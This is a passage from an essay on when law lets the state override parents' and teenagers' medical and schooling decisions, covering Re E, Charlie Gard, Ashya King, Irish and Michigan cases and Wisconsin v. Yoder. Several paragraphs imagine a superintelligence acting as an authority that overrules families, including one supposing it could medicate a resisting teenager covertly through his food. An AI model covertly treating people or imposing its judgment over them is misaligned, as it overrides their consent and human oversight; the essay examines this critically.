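The best-known example is *Re E*, from 1990. A boy who was almost sixteen had leukaemia, and his doctors wanted to use drugs that would make blood transfusions necessary. He and his parents were Jehovah's Witnesses and refused. Mr Justice Ward found him intelligent but thought he did not grasp how he would die or how watching it would affect his family. Ward said a court should be very slow to let a child "martyr himself", and he authorised the transfusions. After the boy turned eighteen, he refused blood again and died.

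Ward's order worked by the principle in *Prince*, that children should reach an age at which they can choose martyrdom for themselves. This young man reached that age and made his choice. But the order also meant giving blood to a fifteen-year-old who thought it deeply wrong, on the assumption that he might change his mind, and he never did. A superintelligence that could have predicted in 1990 what he would decide as an adult would have had a weaker reason to overrule him, though without the transfusions he would still have lost the extra years of life.

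Irish judges reached different outcomes in two cases involving teenagers in 2026. In February, *In the Matter of E* (Heslin, 2026) authorised transfusions, only as a last resort, for a sixteen-year-old Jehovah's Witness who was 37 weeks pregnant and at increased risk of bleeding during the birth (Irish Legal News, *High Court*). Her parents supported her refusal, but her consultant said that she could not truly weigh the information. Her court-appointed guardian reported that she was not "strongly into her religion at the moment" and that it would be easier for her if someone else decided. The order overruled her stated refusal, but she seems to have wanted someone else to make the decision.

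The other teenager was a seventeen-year-old girl with stage 4 vaginal cancer. According to Echo Live's *Teen who declined cancer treatment has capacity to make decisions*, her GP had told her that her severe and prolonged bleeding was normal. By the time her case came to court, she did not trust her hospital. She was taking a herbal remedy and said she felt better. Tusla, Ireland's child and family agency, applied in May for orders that could have included treatment without her consent. An independent psychiatrist then found that she understood her diagnosis, knew that death was a probable outcome, and thought the side effects of conventional treatment would outweigh any likely benefit. Tusla asked for no further orders, all the parties agreed, and the judge ended the case.

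Nobody contested the outcome, so the case is weak evidence of what an Irish court would do if doctors challenged a capable seventeen-year-old's refusal. Her prognosis was also poor. If she had been refusing a treatment with a 90% chance of curing her, Tusla might have been much slower to withdraw, whatever the psychiatrist found. Judges and doctors describe capacity as a fact about the child, but in practice they may require more of it when the child has more to lose by refusing.

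Sometimes the obstacle to forcing treatment is practical. The Irish Times' *Teenager refusing cancer treatment has 'almost a death wish'* describes an earlier case, in which a seventeen-year-old boy insisted that he did not have the advanced cancer his doctors had found, which sounds like a failure to understand his situation. His mother wanted the court to force treatment on him, but the judge refused and said he could do no more. A transfusion takes a few hours, but chemotherapy takes months, and a hospital would have to repeatedly restrain a nearly grown man. A superintelligence might be able to treat him without a struggle, for instance by putting the drug in his food, so it would need another reason not to.

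### Whether the parents' reasons matter

Irish courts, like Diekema, treat the parents' motives as irrelevant. A judge can override parents only on clear and convincing evidence that their decision harms the child enough to be a failure of parental duty. Heslin admitted that parents might find the phrase "parental failure" hard to hear. He explained that it refers to the effect on the child, and that loving and sincere parents can fail in a single decision.

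The same approach applies when almost nobody shares a parent's reasons. The Irish Times' *Judge orders potentially life-saving medication for girl against mother's wishes* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Judge Conor Dignam ordered epilepsy medication for a teenager whose mother blamed the seizures on "electromagnetic" forces. The girl's father supported Tusla's application, so someone had to choose between the parents in any case.

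American law is less consistent. In 1974 the federal government began requiring states that wanted child-abuse funding to exempt parents who relied on religious healing from their definitions of neglect. It dropped the requirement in 1983, but most states kept their exemptions. The Pew Research Center found that 34 states had exemptions in their civil child-abuse laws in 2016, and at least six had exemptions that covered manslaughter. Oregon had repealed its exemptions in 2011, after a series of deaths among children in a faith-healing church.

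These exemptions mostly protect parents from a finding of neglect or from punishment. They seldom stop a judge from ordering treatment, and federal law requires states to be able to seek such orders when a child needs care to prevent serious harm. But a judge can act only if somebody reports the case. The paediatrician Seth Asser and the campaigner Rita Swan studied 172 children who died between 1975 and 1995 after their families relied on faith healing, and found that 140 had conditions that more than 90% of children survive with medical care. Most of those refusals would easily have met Diekema's conditions. An authority that knew about every sick child would not have needed anyone to report them, whatever the statutes exempted.

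Michigan legislators are considering a broader exemption that does not depend on religion. *Is ignoring a child's doctor 'neglect'?* (Newman, 2026) describes the case behind it. In 2022, five-year-old Serenity Towe's spine was deteriorating, and over several months doctors urged a bone marrow biopsy to find out why. Her mother opposed the biopsy and gave her a large daily dose of cannabis oil, with vitamins, turmeric and cayenne pepper. Child-protection officials investigated. Serenity is now nine, and a photograph in the article shows her holding a toy cat whose shirt congratulates her on three years free of cancer.

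Michigan's *House Bill No. 5163* (2025), which supporters call Serenity's Law, would amend the state's Child Protection Law. A Republican-led House committee passed it in June 2026. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the bill would treat a parent's refusal of a treatment plan as evidence against neglect. Officials could overcome that only with clear and convincing evidence that refusing the plan immediately would result in imminent harm.

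Diekema's principle and the bill both require imminent harm, but the bill also requires clear and convincing evidence of it. Officials could hardly have had that evidence in Serenity's case, because her mother refused the biopsy meant to diagnose her illness. A rule that demands strong proof of harm therefore gives the most protection to parents who refuse early, before anyone knows what is wrong. A superintelligence that could diagnose a child from a blood sample or the way she walked would remove much of that protection without any change to the statute.

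States require vaccination largely to protect other people, so the argument for it is different. Diekema considers only the child's own good, and on that basis his principle rarely justifies compulsory vaccination. In a well-vaccinated town, for example, an unvaccinated child will probably never be exposed to measles. A child with a deep, dirty wound and no protection against tetanus is an exception, but even then the state may give her only the tetanus vaccine, not the chickenpox vaccine.

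The legal fight over vaccines is about religious exemptions from school requirements. In December 2025, the Supreme Court for the first time set aside a ruling that had upheld a mandate with no such exemption (Rothschild, 2026, *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR as Doctrinal Signal*). But in September 2026 it refused to block New York's rules during an appeal, though Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have blocked them (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, *Order List*). In December it denied a Maine father's request to exempt his son (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*).

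### How better medicine moves the line

Before 1922 a child with type 1 diabetes died whatever her parents did, so parents who prayed and kept her away from doctors did her little harm. Once doctors began to treat diabetes with insulin, the same refusal became one of the clearest cases for overruling a parent, without any need to change the meaning of "serious harm".

The cancer cases work the same way, although they don't by themselves show a change over time. Hodgkin's lymphoma was already highly curable in 1991, so Daniel's parents would probably have lost then too. But the outlook for boys like Colin has improved. In a trial that Minard-Colin and colleagues published in 2020, about 95% of children with advanced Burkitt's lymphoma or closely related cancers were alive three years after starting the best treatment. A court applying the Delaware judges' reasoning today would very likely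 order the chemotherapy.

Nina, the girl in the restaurant booth, was only mildly tired, so her case stayed below the threshold however good the alternative was. But a child with a deadly illness faces grave harm from the start, and the state stays out only if there is no good remedy. Diekema asks whether the parents' choice raises the risk of serious harm "as compared to other options". Each new cure adds an option, which raises *s* and therefore *s* − *r*.

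A superintelligence that could safely cure most childhood diseases would therefore overrule parents in many cases that courts now leave to them, while applying the courts' own test. This is hard to object to, because the standard of harm would be the same and the children it saved would have died under the old medicine. But the number of overruled parents would grow, and it would be impossible to tell from the count alone whether the cause was better medicine or less tolerance of parents' choices.

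Diekema's requirement of imminent harm would become hard to apply. He assumes that a harm needing immediate action will also happen soon, as with a bleeding child. Suppose a superintelligence develops an injection that prevents heart disease for life but works only in the first month after birth, and the parents refuse it. The harm is sixty years away, but the child will never be able to make the choice herself. If "imminent" refers to the harm, the parents may refuse. If it refers to the need to act, they probably may not refuse, and the authority could then impose a long list of such injections on every newborn.

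Better medicine can also end the conflict by providing a milder option. Diekema rules out compulsion when such an option would prevent the harm and be more acceptable to the parents. He recommends that doctors look for bloodless alternatives and bring in church elders when there is time. The pregnant Irish girl was willing to accept cell salvage, in which doctors collect a patient's own blood and return it to her, but her consultant could not rely on it in a sudden, heavy haemorrhage. If it had been dependable, the court would probably not have had to decide the case.

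A superintelligence could develop many more treatments that parents would accept. Jehovah's Witnesses object to blood and not to medicine in general, so a good enough substitute would satisfy most of them. Many parents who refuse chemotherapy fear what it does to a child, and a gentle cure would remove that fear. Better treatments would not help with parents who object to all medicine, or with the Irish mother who does not accept that her daughter has epilepsy. The superintelligence would have to change that mother's mind about the diagnosis or overrule her.

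## Charlie Gard and the argument for a harm threshold in medicine

Most of the parents in the treatment cases so far refused something that doctors wanted to give, but Charlie Gard's parents wanted more treatment than his doctors thought right. They found an American specialist willing to try it and raised the money, but in 2017 the English courts stopped them. Their lawyers argued that judges should not interfere unless the parents' plan would cause Charlie significant harm. The parents lost in every court, but some academics and campaigners still think English law should adopt the rule they asked for.

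### The illness and the American offer

Charlie seemed healthy at his birth on 4 August 2016. Within weeks his parents, Connie Yates and Chris Gard, noticed that he could not lift his head as other babies did. On 11 October he went into Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, drowsy and breathing shallowly.

Francis (2017), the High Court judge in *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors*, described what the doctors found. Charlie had inherited a faulty copy of the RRM2B gene from each parent. Cells need this gene to maintain the DNA in their mitochondria, which turn food and oxygen into energy. His muscles had 6% of the normal amount of this DNA, and doctors diagnose the disease when the level is below 35%. By the spring he could not move his arms and legs or breathe without a ventilator. He was deaf and had severe epilepsy.

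Charlie's mother had read about nucleoside therapy, a powder mixed into a patient's feed. Eighteen patients with a related disease, caused by a mutation in the TK2 gene, had taken it. All were alive, and most had gained weight. But the TK2 disease mainly attacks muscle and usually spares the brain, and to help Charlie the drug would have to pass from his blood into his brain. Nobody had tried the therapy on his disease, even in mice. An American neurologist, Dr Hirano, said there was a "theoretical possibility" that it would help.

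The hospital was at first willing to try the therapy. In early January 2017 its doctors drafted an application to the ethics committee, which was to meet on the 13th. A few days before the meeting, Charlie began having seizures, which continued on and off until the 27th. His doctors concluded that the damage to his brain was severe and irreversible, and told his parents that the therapy would only prolong his suffering. One consultant wrote to another that the "parents are spanner in the works", and the parents later read the email in the hospital's records.

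On 24 February the hospital asked the High Court to declare that doctors could lawfully withdraw the ventilator, withhold the therapy and give Charlie only palliative care. The court appointed a guardian to represent Charlie independently of his parents and the hospital. Members of the public gave about £1.2 million for treatment in America, although Francis found that the case had never been about money.

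### The rulings

The two sides were closer than the publicity suggested. Charlie's parents did not want to keep him alive as he was. "We would not fight for the quality of life he has now," his father told the court. They wanted to try the therapy for three months, and said they would let him go if it did not help.

Charlie's parents disagreed with the doctors mainly about his condition. His mother said that he enjoyed being tickled and that she could tell when he was asleep. A nurse who had spent more than two hundred hours at his bedside had never seen him respond to his parents, and thought nobody could know whether he felt pain, pleasure or comfort. The hospital's leading expert thought the ventilator and the suctioning probably caused him more than a little pain.

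Hirano gave evidence by telephone without having examined Charlie. After seeing the latest recordings of Charlie's brain activity, he said Charlie was probably in the terminal stage of his illness and the therapy was very unlikely to help. He would still have treated him in America if the parents wanted it and could pay. The expert the parents had hired agreed with the hospital on almost everything.

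Francis ruled for the hospital on 11 April. He put the chance of benefit "as close to zero as makes no difference", so the therapy could not be in Charlie's interests. Nobody in the case, including his parents, thought that his life should continue as it was without the therapy, so the doctors could withdraw the ventilator.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the parents' appeal on 23 May, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 8 June. In *Gard and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights declared their complaint inadmissible by a majority on 28 June. Throughout, the hospital had to keep ventilating a child it believed it was hurting. When the Supreme Court justices extended the delay so that the European judges could consider the case, they said they had never been in such a position.

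Within days the parents' solicitors wrote that new laboratory findings had improved the odds, and the hospital went back to Mr Justice Francis. By then President Trump and the Vatican had become involved in the dispute. Hirano came to London to see Charlie at the judge's invitation. A whole-body scan showed that Charlie had no muscle left in some places. On 24 July his parents accepted that nothing could help him, and Francis (2017), in *GOSH v Gard*, confirmed the April ruling. Charlie died four days later, a week before his first birthday.

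### Why there was no threshold to cross

Unlike a council seeking a care order, a hospital that disagrees with parents about treatment does not have to prove significant harm. It usually applies under the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, which derives from parens patriae, and the judge decides the case using the welfare test in section 1 of the *Children Act 1989*.

Francis expected people to ask why the parents could not simply decide. He answered that parents have the power to consent to treatment, but "overriding control" belongs to the court. He rejected the popular idea that the health service could decide Charlie's fate, since the hospital had gone to court because it lacked that power. This is a fair defence of the hospital, but it does not explain why a disagreement should be enough to transfer the decision from the parents to a judge.

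Withdrawal cases look different to lawyers than to the public because doctors who ventilate a patient are invading his body and need legal authority to do it. The Supreme Court decided in 2013, in a case about an adult, that judges must therefore ask whether it is lawful to give a treatment, not whether it is lawful to withhold it. If ventilation is not in a child's best interests, the doctors have no right to continue it. Judges start from a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life, but pain and a very poor quality of life can outweigh it. Parents' opinions count as evidence because parents know the child. Francis adopted an earlier judgment's view that their wishes are "wholly irrelevant" except for what they show about the value to the child of their relationship.

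### Ashya King

Lawyers for Charlie's parents found support for a different rule in a 2014 case. Surgeons in Southampton had removed a brain tumour from five-year-old Ashya King. His doctors proposed chemotherapy and conventional radiotherapy, and told his parents that children like him had a 70–80% chance of surviving five years. His parents wanted proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy that does less damage to surrounding tissue. The health service paid for some children to have it abroad, but not those with Ashya's type of tumour, because specialists considered the advantage unproven and worried about delay.

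On 28 August Ashya's parents took him out of the hospital and drove to Spain. He was still being fed through a tube in his nose, and hospital staff said nobody had trained his parents to use it. The High Court made him a ward of court. English prosecutors obtained a European arrest warrant, and the Spanish authorities jailed his parents, which left Ashya alone in a hospital in Malaga for several days.

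After a public outcry the prosecutors dropped the warrant, and on 5 September the High Court allowed the parents to take him to a proton clinic in Prague. In *King (A Child), Re*, the judge, Baker (2014), wrote that the state "has no business interfering" with parents' decisions unless unreasonable care is causing the child significant harm or is likely to do so. He thought the first intervention justified, because a sick child was crossing Europe without medical help. But by September the parents had a coherent plan, with a clinic and funding. Baker found both conventional radiotherapy and proton therapy reasonable and left the choice to the family.

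Charlie's lawyers based a general rule on this. They accepted that the child's best interests should govern when parents oppose the doctors' plan but have no viable alternative treatment. If the parents do have one, the lawyers argued, a judge may override their choice only when it is likely to cause the child significant harm. According to *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them*, this threshold would apply only if the parents had found a doctor willing to treat the child and the money to pay for it.

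These limits make the argument more attractive. English law does not force doctors to give treatment they think clinically wrong, but Charlie's parents were only asking the hospital to let him be treated elsewhere. Their lawyers also argued that the hospital, as a public body, had no power to seek an order against a treatment it was not going to provide.

### The Court of Appeal's answer

The appeal judges thought the argument failed on the facts. Francis had found that the therapy had no potential benefit, so the parents had no viable alternative to choose. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the law recognised two kinds of case.

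The court still rejected the argument for a harm threshold. It wrote that the "sole principle" is that the child's best interests must prevail, even over parents who act from the best of motives. It added that parents in such a crisis may lose their objectivity and be willing to try anything. The court read *King* as an example of the ordinary rule. Neither kind of radiotherapy was better than the other, so the judge could readily leave the choice to the parents. On this reading, parental preference decides a case only when the options are about equally good for the child. *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them* further distinguishes *King*, where harm mattered because the authorities had first intervened for fear that Ashya would get no treatment at all.

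Finally, the judges said that Charlie's parents would have lost even under the harm test they proposed. The powder itself might do no worse than upset his bowels, but to take it he would have to stay on the ventilator and travel to America, which was likely to expose him to continued pain and distress. The Supreme Court agreed. The European Court of Human Rights noted a broad consensus that a child's best interests must be paramount, but it did not choose between the tests because the parents would have lost under either.

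This last reason depends on what counts as part of the parents' plan. The therapy alone was not harmful, but three more months of intensive care probably were. It seems right to count the intensive care, because the plan could not work without it. Even so, the finding of harm rested on pain that no witness could be sure Charlie felt.

The parents' rule would have made a difference in a less hopeless case. Suppose a treatment abroad offers a baby a 5% chance of real improvement but would cause three months of moderate discomfort. A judge applying the best-interests test might well decide that the chance is not worth the discomfort. Under the parents' rule, she would have to let them try the treatment unless she found that the discomfort amounted to significant harm.

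### The proposal and its critics

Auckland and Goold (2019), in *Parental Rights, Best Interests and Significant Harms*, turned the lawyers' argument into a proposal for reform. They object that courts can now take over a medical decision whenever the child's welfare is at stake, as it always is in a dispute about a sick child. They propose that parents choose among the available medical options, and that a court intervene only if the parents' choice carries a "serious risk of significant harm". The court would then decide according to the child's best interests. Section 31 already uses this two-stage structure for children in care.

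They do not make an exception for parents who have the facts wrong. *Pater Knows Best* reports their view that parents make factual mistakes about their children all the time, and that most of these are not serious enough to justify intruding on the family. The article accepts this for a choice between two broadly equal treatments but not for Charlie, whose parents believed in a therapy that the scientific evidence did not support. The objection is sound within its limits, but it does not defeat the proposal, because a mistake about treatment that would keep a suffering child on a ventilator is likely to cross the harm threshold. It is less clear why a judge should correct a mistake that does little damage.

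Birchley had made a broader criticism in *Harm is all you need* (2015), before Charlie was born. He took Diekema's harm principle as his example and drew on English judges' experience with section 31. He noticed that judges seldom use the word "harm" when they sympathise with the parents. When a judge orders a blood transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses, she speaks of the child's best interests, and Birchley thinks this is because "harm" sounds like an accusation of bad parenting. A harm threshold would require her to make that accusation against devoted parents before she could help their child.

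He also thinks that harm to the child is too narrow a ground. Parents' decisions about vaccination affect other people's children, and a decision about one sibling may have to take another into account. If harm were the only ground for going to court, lawyers would describe every concern as a harm, and the word would lose the plain meaning that made it attractive. Birchley adds that people disagree about what counts as harm in the hardest cases, where letting a child die by withdrawing treatment may be seen as a catastrophic harm or as no harm at all.

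His best evidence that the harm threshold is vague comes from four cases of childless couples of African origin who lived in Britain and went to clinics in Africa for fertility treatment. Most of them paid large sums. The women went through what they took to be labour, and the clinics gave them babies who, as DNA tests proved, were not theirs. The women remained convinced that they had given birth. Everyone agreed that they looked after the babies very well. In one case the judge found a risk of significant harm, because the boy would grow up believing that his birth was a miracle and might one day learn the truth. The boy went permanently to another home. In two other cases, according to media reports, the couple kept the child. The outcome of the fourth is not public.

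These cases show that a harm threshold does not make judges agree, but they do not support Birchley's conclusion that it would work just like the best-interests test. Both tests leave some cases unclear, but not the same ones. Judges applying a harm threshold may disagree about a baby from a trafficking clinic, but none of them would find significant harm in Nina's late nights at the restaurant. Under the best-interests test, any of them might think she would be better off at her aunt's.

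The objection that a harm threshold stigmatizes parents depends partly on how the threshold is worded. Section 31's reasonable-parent standard encourages councils to collect evidence of the parents' failings, while German and Dutch law, described below, focus on the danger to the child. The best-interests test did not spare Charlie's parents stigma, since the Court of Appeal told them that their plan was likely to make him suffer.

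Wilkinson and Nair (2016), in *Harm isn't all you need*, replied to Birchley by separating what parents ought to do from what the law should make them do. They argued that parents ought to do what is best for a child, but that the law should override them only when their choice meets a harm threshold. The zone of parental discretion consists of the choices that are not in the child's best interests but do not meet that threshold.

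One of their examples is vitamin K, which protects newborns against a rare bleeding disorder. Population studies suggest that an injection works better than drops by mouth, but no randomised trial has compared the two. If parents insist on drops, a doctor who believes the studies should try to persuade them to accept the injection. It would be odd for a judge to order it, although on the evidence it is probably the better choice. The best-interests standard, applied literally, would require her to order it if anyone brought the case. In practice nobody does, so hospitals' good sense already serves as an unofficial threshold. A superintelligence that noticed every such case would need an official one.

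### How past cases would have come out

Most of this debate is about what a threshold would do in theory, but Neefjes (2023), in *The Effects of Introducing a Harm Threshold for Medical Treatment Decisions*, examined court decisions. She searched legal databases for disputes between parents and doctors from 1990 to mid-2022 in England and Wales, and in the Netherlands and Germany, which have used a harm threshold for more than a century. To keep the cases comparable, she left out those about withdrawing treatment, which Dutch and German courts generally cannot hear. That left 25 English, 13 Dutch and 10 German cases, nearly all about parents who refused treatment. She also examined eight English judgments about medical treatment in care proceedings, where the section 31 threshold already applies.

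The results were much the same under either test. Judges authorised treatment in 30 of the 32 cases where the refused treatment was meant to save the child's life, and in 12 of the other 14.

Both exceptions among the less urgent cases came from courts using a harm threshold. Deaf parents in Germany refused a cochlear implant for their youngest child. The court weighed the harm of not hearing against the many hours the child would have to spend away from home learning to speak, and left the decision to the parents. A Dutch court declined to order a kidney transplant for a child who was stable on dialysis. The transplant was meant mainly to prevent heart disease in adulthood, and the child could decide about it then.

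In all eight care cases, the judge accepted the medical evidence and found that the harm threshold was met. In one, the parents wanted to tube-feed their child ordinary food from a blender. Nobody had shown that this was worse than commercial feed, but the judge ordered commercial feed because the doctor preferred it. A threshold gives parents little protection if doctors supply the evidence of harm and judges defer to them.

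Neefjes concludes that a harm threshold would not give parents much more freedom or keep many disputes out of court. It would matter in two uncommon situations, when a treatment is unlikely to succeed and when the child has lost the ability to suffer. Keeping a child alive can hardly harm her if she feels nothing, so a hospital might not be able to bring a case about withdrawing her ventilator to court. More children might then stay on life support that their doctors considered pointless.

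The comparison of refusals is reasonably persuasive, but the study is weaker on cases like Charlie's. Neefjes had to extrapolate to them from refusals because the foreign courts provided no comparison. She could also count only reported judgments. Some parents give way because their solicitor tells them they would lose under the best interests test, and a search of court reports would not show whether a harm threshold would change what they do.

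### Campaigns to change the law

Parents in later cases made the same argument. In 2018 the parents of Alfie Evans, a toddler on a ventilator in Liverpool, asked the UK Supreme Court to require proof of significant harm before a judge could reject their plans for him. The court's *Permission to appeal determination* records their complaint that English law was illogical. The justices refused to hear the appeal.

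Campaigners asked Parliament for a "Charlie's Law" and an "Alfie's Law". In 2020 Baroness Finlay, a professor of palliative medicine, introduced a bill in the House of Lords that came close to the rule in the parents' argument. It would have stopped courts from blocking treatment that parents had arranged at a reputable hospital, unless the treatment carried a disproportionate risk of significant harm. The bill did not become law. The Health and Care Act 2022 instead required the government to commission a review of such disputes, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published in 2023.

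In December 2023, Archard, Cave and Brierley defended the best interests standard against the campaign for a harm threshold, on ethical, legal and clinical grounds, in *How should we decide how to treat the child*. They wrote that the number of cases reaching the courts was growing fast. English judges were still deciding these cases without a harm threshold.

### Tafida Raqeeb

Parents can win under the best interests test. Tafida Raqeeb was four when a blood vessel burst in her brain in February 2019. She needed a ventilator but was otherwise stable. Her doctors in London thought they should let her die, but her parents wanted to take her to a children's hospital in Genoa that had agreed to treat her. That October, Mr Justice MacDonald refused the hospital's application to withdraw life support, and she went to Italy.

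MacDonald used the same test as Francis. According to Neefjes, he found that Tafida had minimal awareness and that this was enough to justify continuing treatment, because it burdened her so little. Her case is one of a group in which judges accepted that the child could not suffer. MacDonald also gave weight to her Muslim family's beliefs about the sanctity of life.

Pippa Knight was one of the children in that group who died. She was in a persistent vegetative state, and her mother's lawyers argued that treatment could not harm a child who felt nothing. In 2021 the judge decided that the daily handling and suctioning were still burdens on her, and that doctors could stop ventilating her. Pippa seems to have had no awareness and Tafida a little, but the judges also seem to have placed a different value on the life each girl had left.

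### What more knowledge would settle

A superintelligence could have ended the dispute over Charlie much sooner. His parents and doctors disagreed about whether he slept and woke, how badly his brain was damaged, whether the drug would reach it and what the drug would do there. These are questions of fact. Both sides agreed that a life like his was not worth prolonging without hope of improvement. When the July scans showed how little could be done, his parents changed their minds, and Francis only had to confirm what everyone now accepted. An authority that could predict the therapy's effect in December would have either spared the family the lawsuit or shown the hospital that it should start treatment before the seizures.

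Pain is a harder question, because Charlie's doctors had to infer it from a baby who could not react. A superintelligence that understood how brains produce suffering might be able to measure his. If it also had an accurate figure for the chance of benefit, it could say exactly how much suffering the parents were asking him to endure and how likely he was to gain from it. A zero chance would settle the dispute, but if the chance was 5%, people could know every fact and still disagree about whether to take it.

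Better scans would not have settled whether Tafida's life was worth prolonging. Suppose everyone agrees that a girl is faintly aware, feels no pain, will never recover and could live on a ventilator for years. Her parents may think her life is sacred, while another couple with a child in the same state may think keeping their child alive is an indignity. No further fact about either child would show which couple was right.

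English judges ask what the child would want, which gives some guidance for a five-year-old with a religious upbringing but almost none for a baby. Under best interests, a superintelligence would have to decide whether such a life was good for the child. It could then impose its answer on both families, though its medical knowledge would give it no special authority on that question. Under a harm threshold, it would probably have to leave both couples alone. The first child would then live and the second would die, only because their parents believed different things. That result is uncomfortable, but it seems worse for a single authority to decide the value of such lives for every family.

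## Amish schooling and the child's right to an open future

Disputes about medical treatment usually end within a year or two. A child whose parents give her too little schooling may notice no loss at the time, and she may be thirty before anyone can tell how much it harmed her. Judges have to decide her case when she is fourteen, healthy and often content, although the harm will affect her as an adult.

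### Three children in Green County

Three fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, declined to send their children to high school after the children finished eighth grade at public school. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller belonged to the Old Order Amish, a Christian community whose members farm, dress plainly and do without cars, telephones and television. Adin Yutzy belonged to a related Mennonite church. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen, and a county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

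Before the trial, their lawyer proposed a settlement based on an arrangement already used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week with an Amish teacher, did farm and household work the rest of the time and kept a journal of it. The state superintendent refused on the ground that this would not be "substantially equivalent" to other children's education.

The Amish fathers won *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) in the U.S. Supreme Court. Wisconsin accepted that their religious beliefs were sincere. The Amish want their children to have eight grades of school so that they can read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders. They object to high school because it emphasizes competition and worldly success, and because it takes children away from home while they should be preparing for adult baptism. John Hostetler, a scholar of Amish life, testified that compulsory high school could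 do the children great psychological harm and would eventually destroy the community. Donald Erickson, an education expert, called the Amish way of learning by doing "ideal" for the lives these children would lead. The Green County Amish were not known to have ever committed a crime or taken public assistance, and none of them was unemployed.

Chief Justice Burger agreed that a state may require schooling to prepare children to be capable citizens and support themselves as adults. But he found that Wisconsin had no evidence that one or two more years of school would add much to the education the Amish already provided. He wrote that parents' power can be limited if their decisions "jeopardize the health or safety of the child" or could burden society. This works much like a harm threshold, and on the evidence, any harm from the Amish practice fell well below it.

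Burger reserved the exemption for religion. The Amish would have lost if they had rejected modern values for philosophical and personal reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond. Burger also stressed their three centuries of history and doubted that many other sects could make the same case. This makes sense as a rule about parents' religious liberty, but it fits badly with concern for the child. A hermit's daughter who leaves school at fourteen, reading as well as Frieda did and just as able to run a farm, has lost no more than Frieda. Under Diekema's requirement that the state treat similar cases alike, it would have to treat both girls the same way.

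Wisconsin's best argument was that some Amish children leave the community and would then need the schooling they had missed. Burger called this "highly speculative" and said there was no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members. But Justice White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that Hostetler had testified to such losses. White wrote that some of these children might wish to become "nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers, or historians". He thought the question was close, but he sided with the parents because the children had already had eight years of school and he could not say that they would be unable to learn more later. He would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused school altogether.

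### Justice Douglas's objection

Of the three children, only Frieda had testified. She said that religion was her only reason for not going to high school, and Justice Douglas thought this settled her father's case but not the other two. Barbara and Vernon might have disagreed with their parents, and no court had asked them. Douglas would have sent their fathers' cases back for new hearings. He thought that if a child mature enough to have a view wanted to go to high school, the state might well be able to override the parents. He cited reports that between 30% and 50% of young people had left some Amish communities. Asking every child concerned would not have been hard, since a 1968 survey had counted only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin.

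Burger replied that the children were not parties, that the state had prosecuted the parents without regard to what the children wanted, and that the Court was not deciding what should happen if a child did object. This is correct as far as the record goes, but exempting Barbara's father also settled her schooling, even though she was not a party.

The judges would also have learned less from a hearing than Douglas hoped. A fifteen-year-old who has never been inside a high school, and whose whole family thinks it endangers her soul, will probably say that she doesn't want to go. She might answer honestly and still give them little idea of what she would want at twenty-five. Douglas's remedy works best for a child who already wants to leave and dares to say so in court.

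### Feinberg's right in trust

In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the American philosopher Joel Feinberg noted that some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or an occupation, belong to adults because only adults can exercise them. But others can violate these rights while the person is still a child. Feinberg's example is a two-month-old baby who cannot walk. Cutting off her legs would already violate her right to walk down the street when she is older. He called such rights "rights-in-trust", because adults hold them for the child until she comes of age.

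Applied to schooling, the open-future argument is that an adult has the right to choose among ways of life, but can acquire some of the abilities needed to choose only in childhood, or only with great difficulty later. On this view, parents who withhold those abilities make part of the adult's choice for her, and the state may stop them on her behalf. Feinberg wrote that an education that fits a child for a single way of life "forecloses irrevocably his other options". *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats *Yoder* as the test case for this right.

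The result of the test depends on how open the child's future has to be. Feinberg sometimes says that education should send the child into the world with as many opportunities as possible. By that standard Wisconsin should have won easily, since two more years of school would surely have given the children some further opportunity. But the same reasoning would support four more years, or a better school than the one in Green County, or taking Nina out of the restaurant in the evenings so that she learns to read faster. This is the best-interests standard again, except that it maximizes the child's opportunities instead of her welfare.

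On a more modest reading, the right requires only that children reach adulthood able to leave, with enough knowledge to see that other ways of life exist and enough skill to start one. Amish schooling arguably met this standard. A study by Hostetler found that by the eighth grade Amish children did about as well in basic skills as other children, and they had also learned to work. Whether that was enough depends on how well they could catch up, the question White raised. Neither side had followed people who left the Amish to see how they managed, which was the most important evidence missing from the case.

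### How open can a childhood be?

In 2003 the philosopher Claudia Mills argued that an open future, in the sense of as many options as possible, is neither possible nor desirable. The first claim is hard to deny. A girl who will become a professional violinist has to practice for thousands of hours before she is old enough to decide whether she wants to, and she cannot spend those hours on gymnastics. A child who grows up speaking Pennsylvania Dutch among forty cousins has something that no one can acquire at twenty-five. Parents who try to keep everything open by giving their son a term of each sport and a visit to each kind of church have in effect closed off the option of growing up inside a faith.

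Mills also doubts that such a childhood is desirable, because it may lack depth. The political theorist William Galston had argued similarly in *Liberal Purposes* (1991) that the greatest danger to children in modern liberal societies was that they would "believe in nothing very deeply at all". He thought that even people who later examine their beliefs critically do better to start with some. In later work he defended *Yoder* because he believed a free society should give people wide room to live as they see fit, even if they do not reflect much on how they live. But he required that members of a community really be able to leave it. They must know of alternatives and be able to judge them, must not have been brainwashed, and must have the skills to get by outside.

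Murdoch identifies a different difficulty in a master's thesis on Feinberg's essay and the main objections to it. She wants to protect children's future autonomy, but finds that Feinberg never adequately explains why self-determination is valuable, so he can be accused of promoting selfishness or moral relativism. An Amish father would raise the same objection. He believes a good life consists of obedience and belonging, so a school that teaches his daughter to treat every commitment as provisional also teaches her that he is wrong.

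Amy Gutmann, the best-known advocate of more civic schooling in this debate, accepts that education can't be neutral between ways of life. But *Democratic Education* (1987) argues that the reasons for giving adults freedom are also reasons for giving children the schooling that will make that freedom worth having. Children will also grow up to vote on matters that affect other people, so they need to be able to weigh arguments and respect people unlike themselves. Gutmann later wrote, in answer to writers such as Galston, that these are mostly the same skills people need to think about their own lives. A school therefore can't easily teach children to question a politician's arguments without also enabling them to question their church's.

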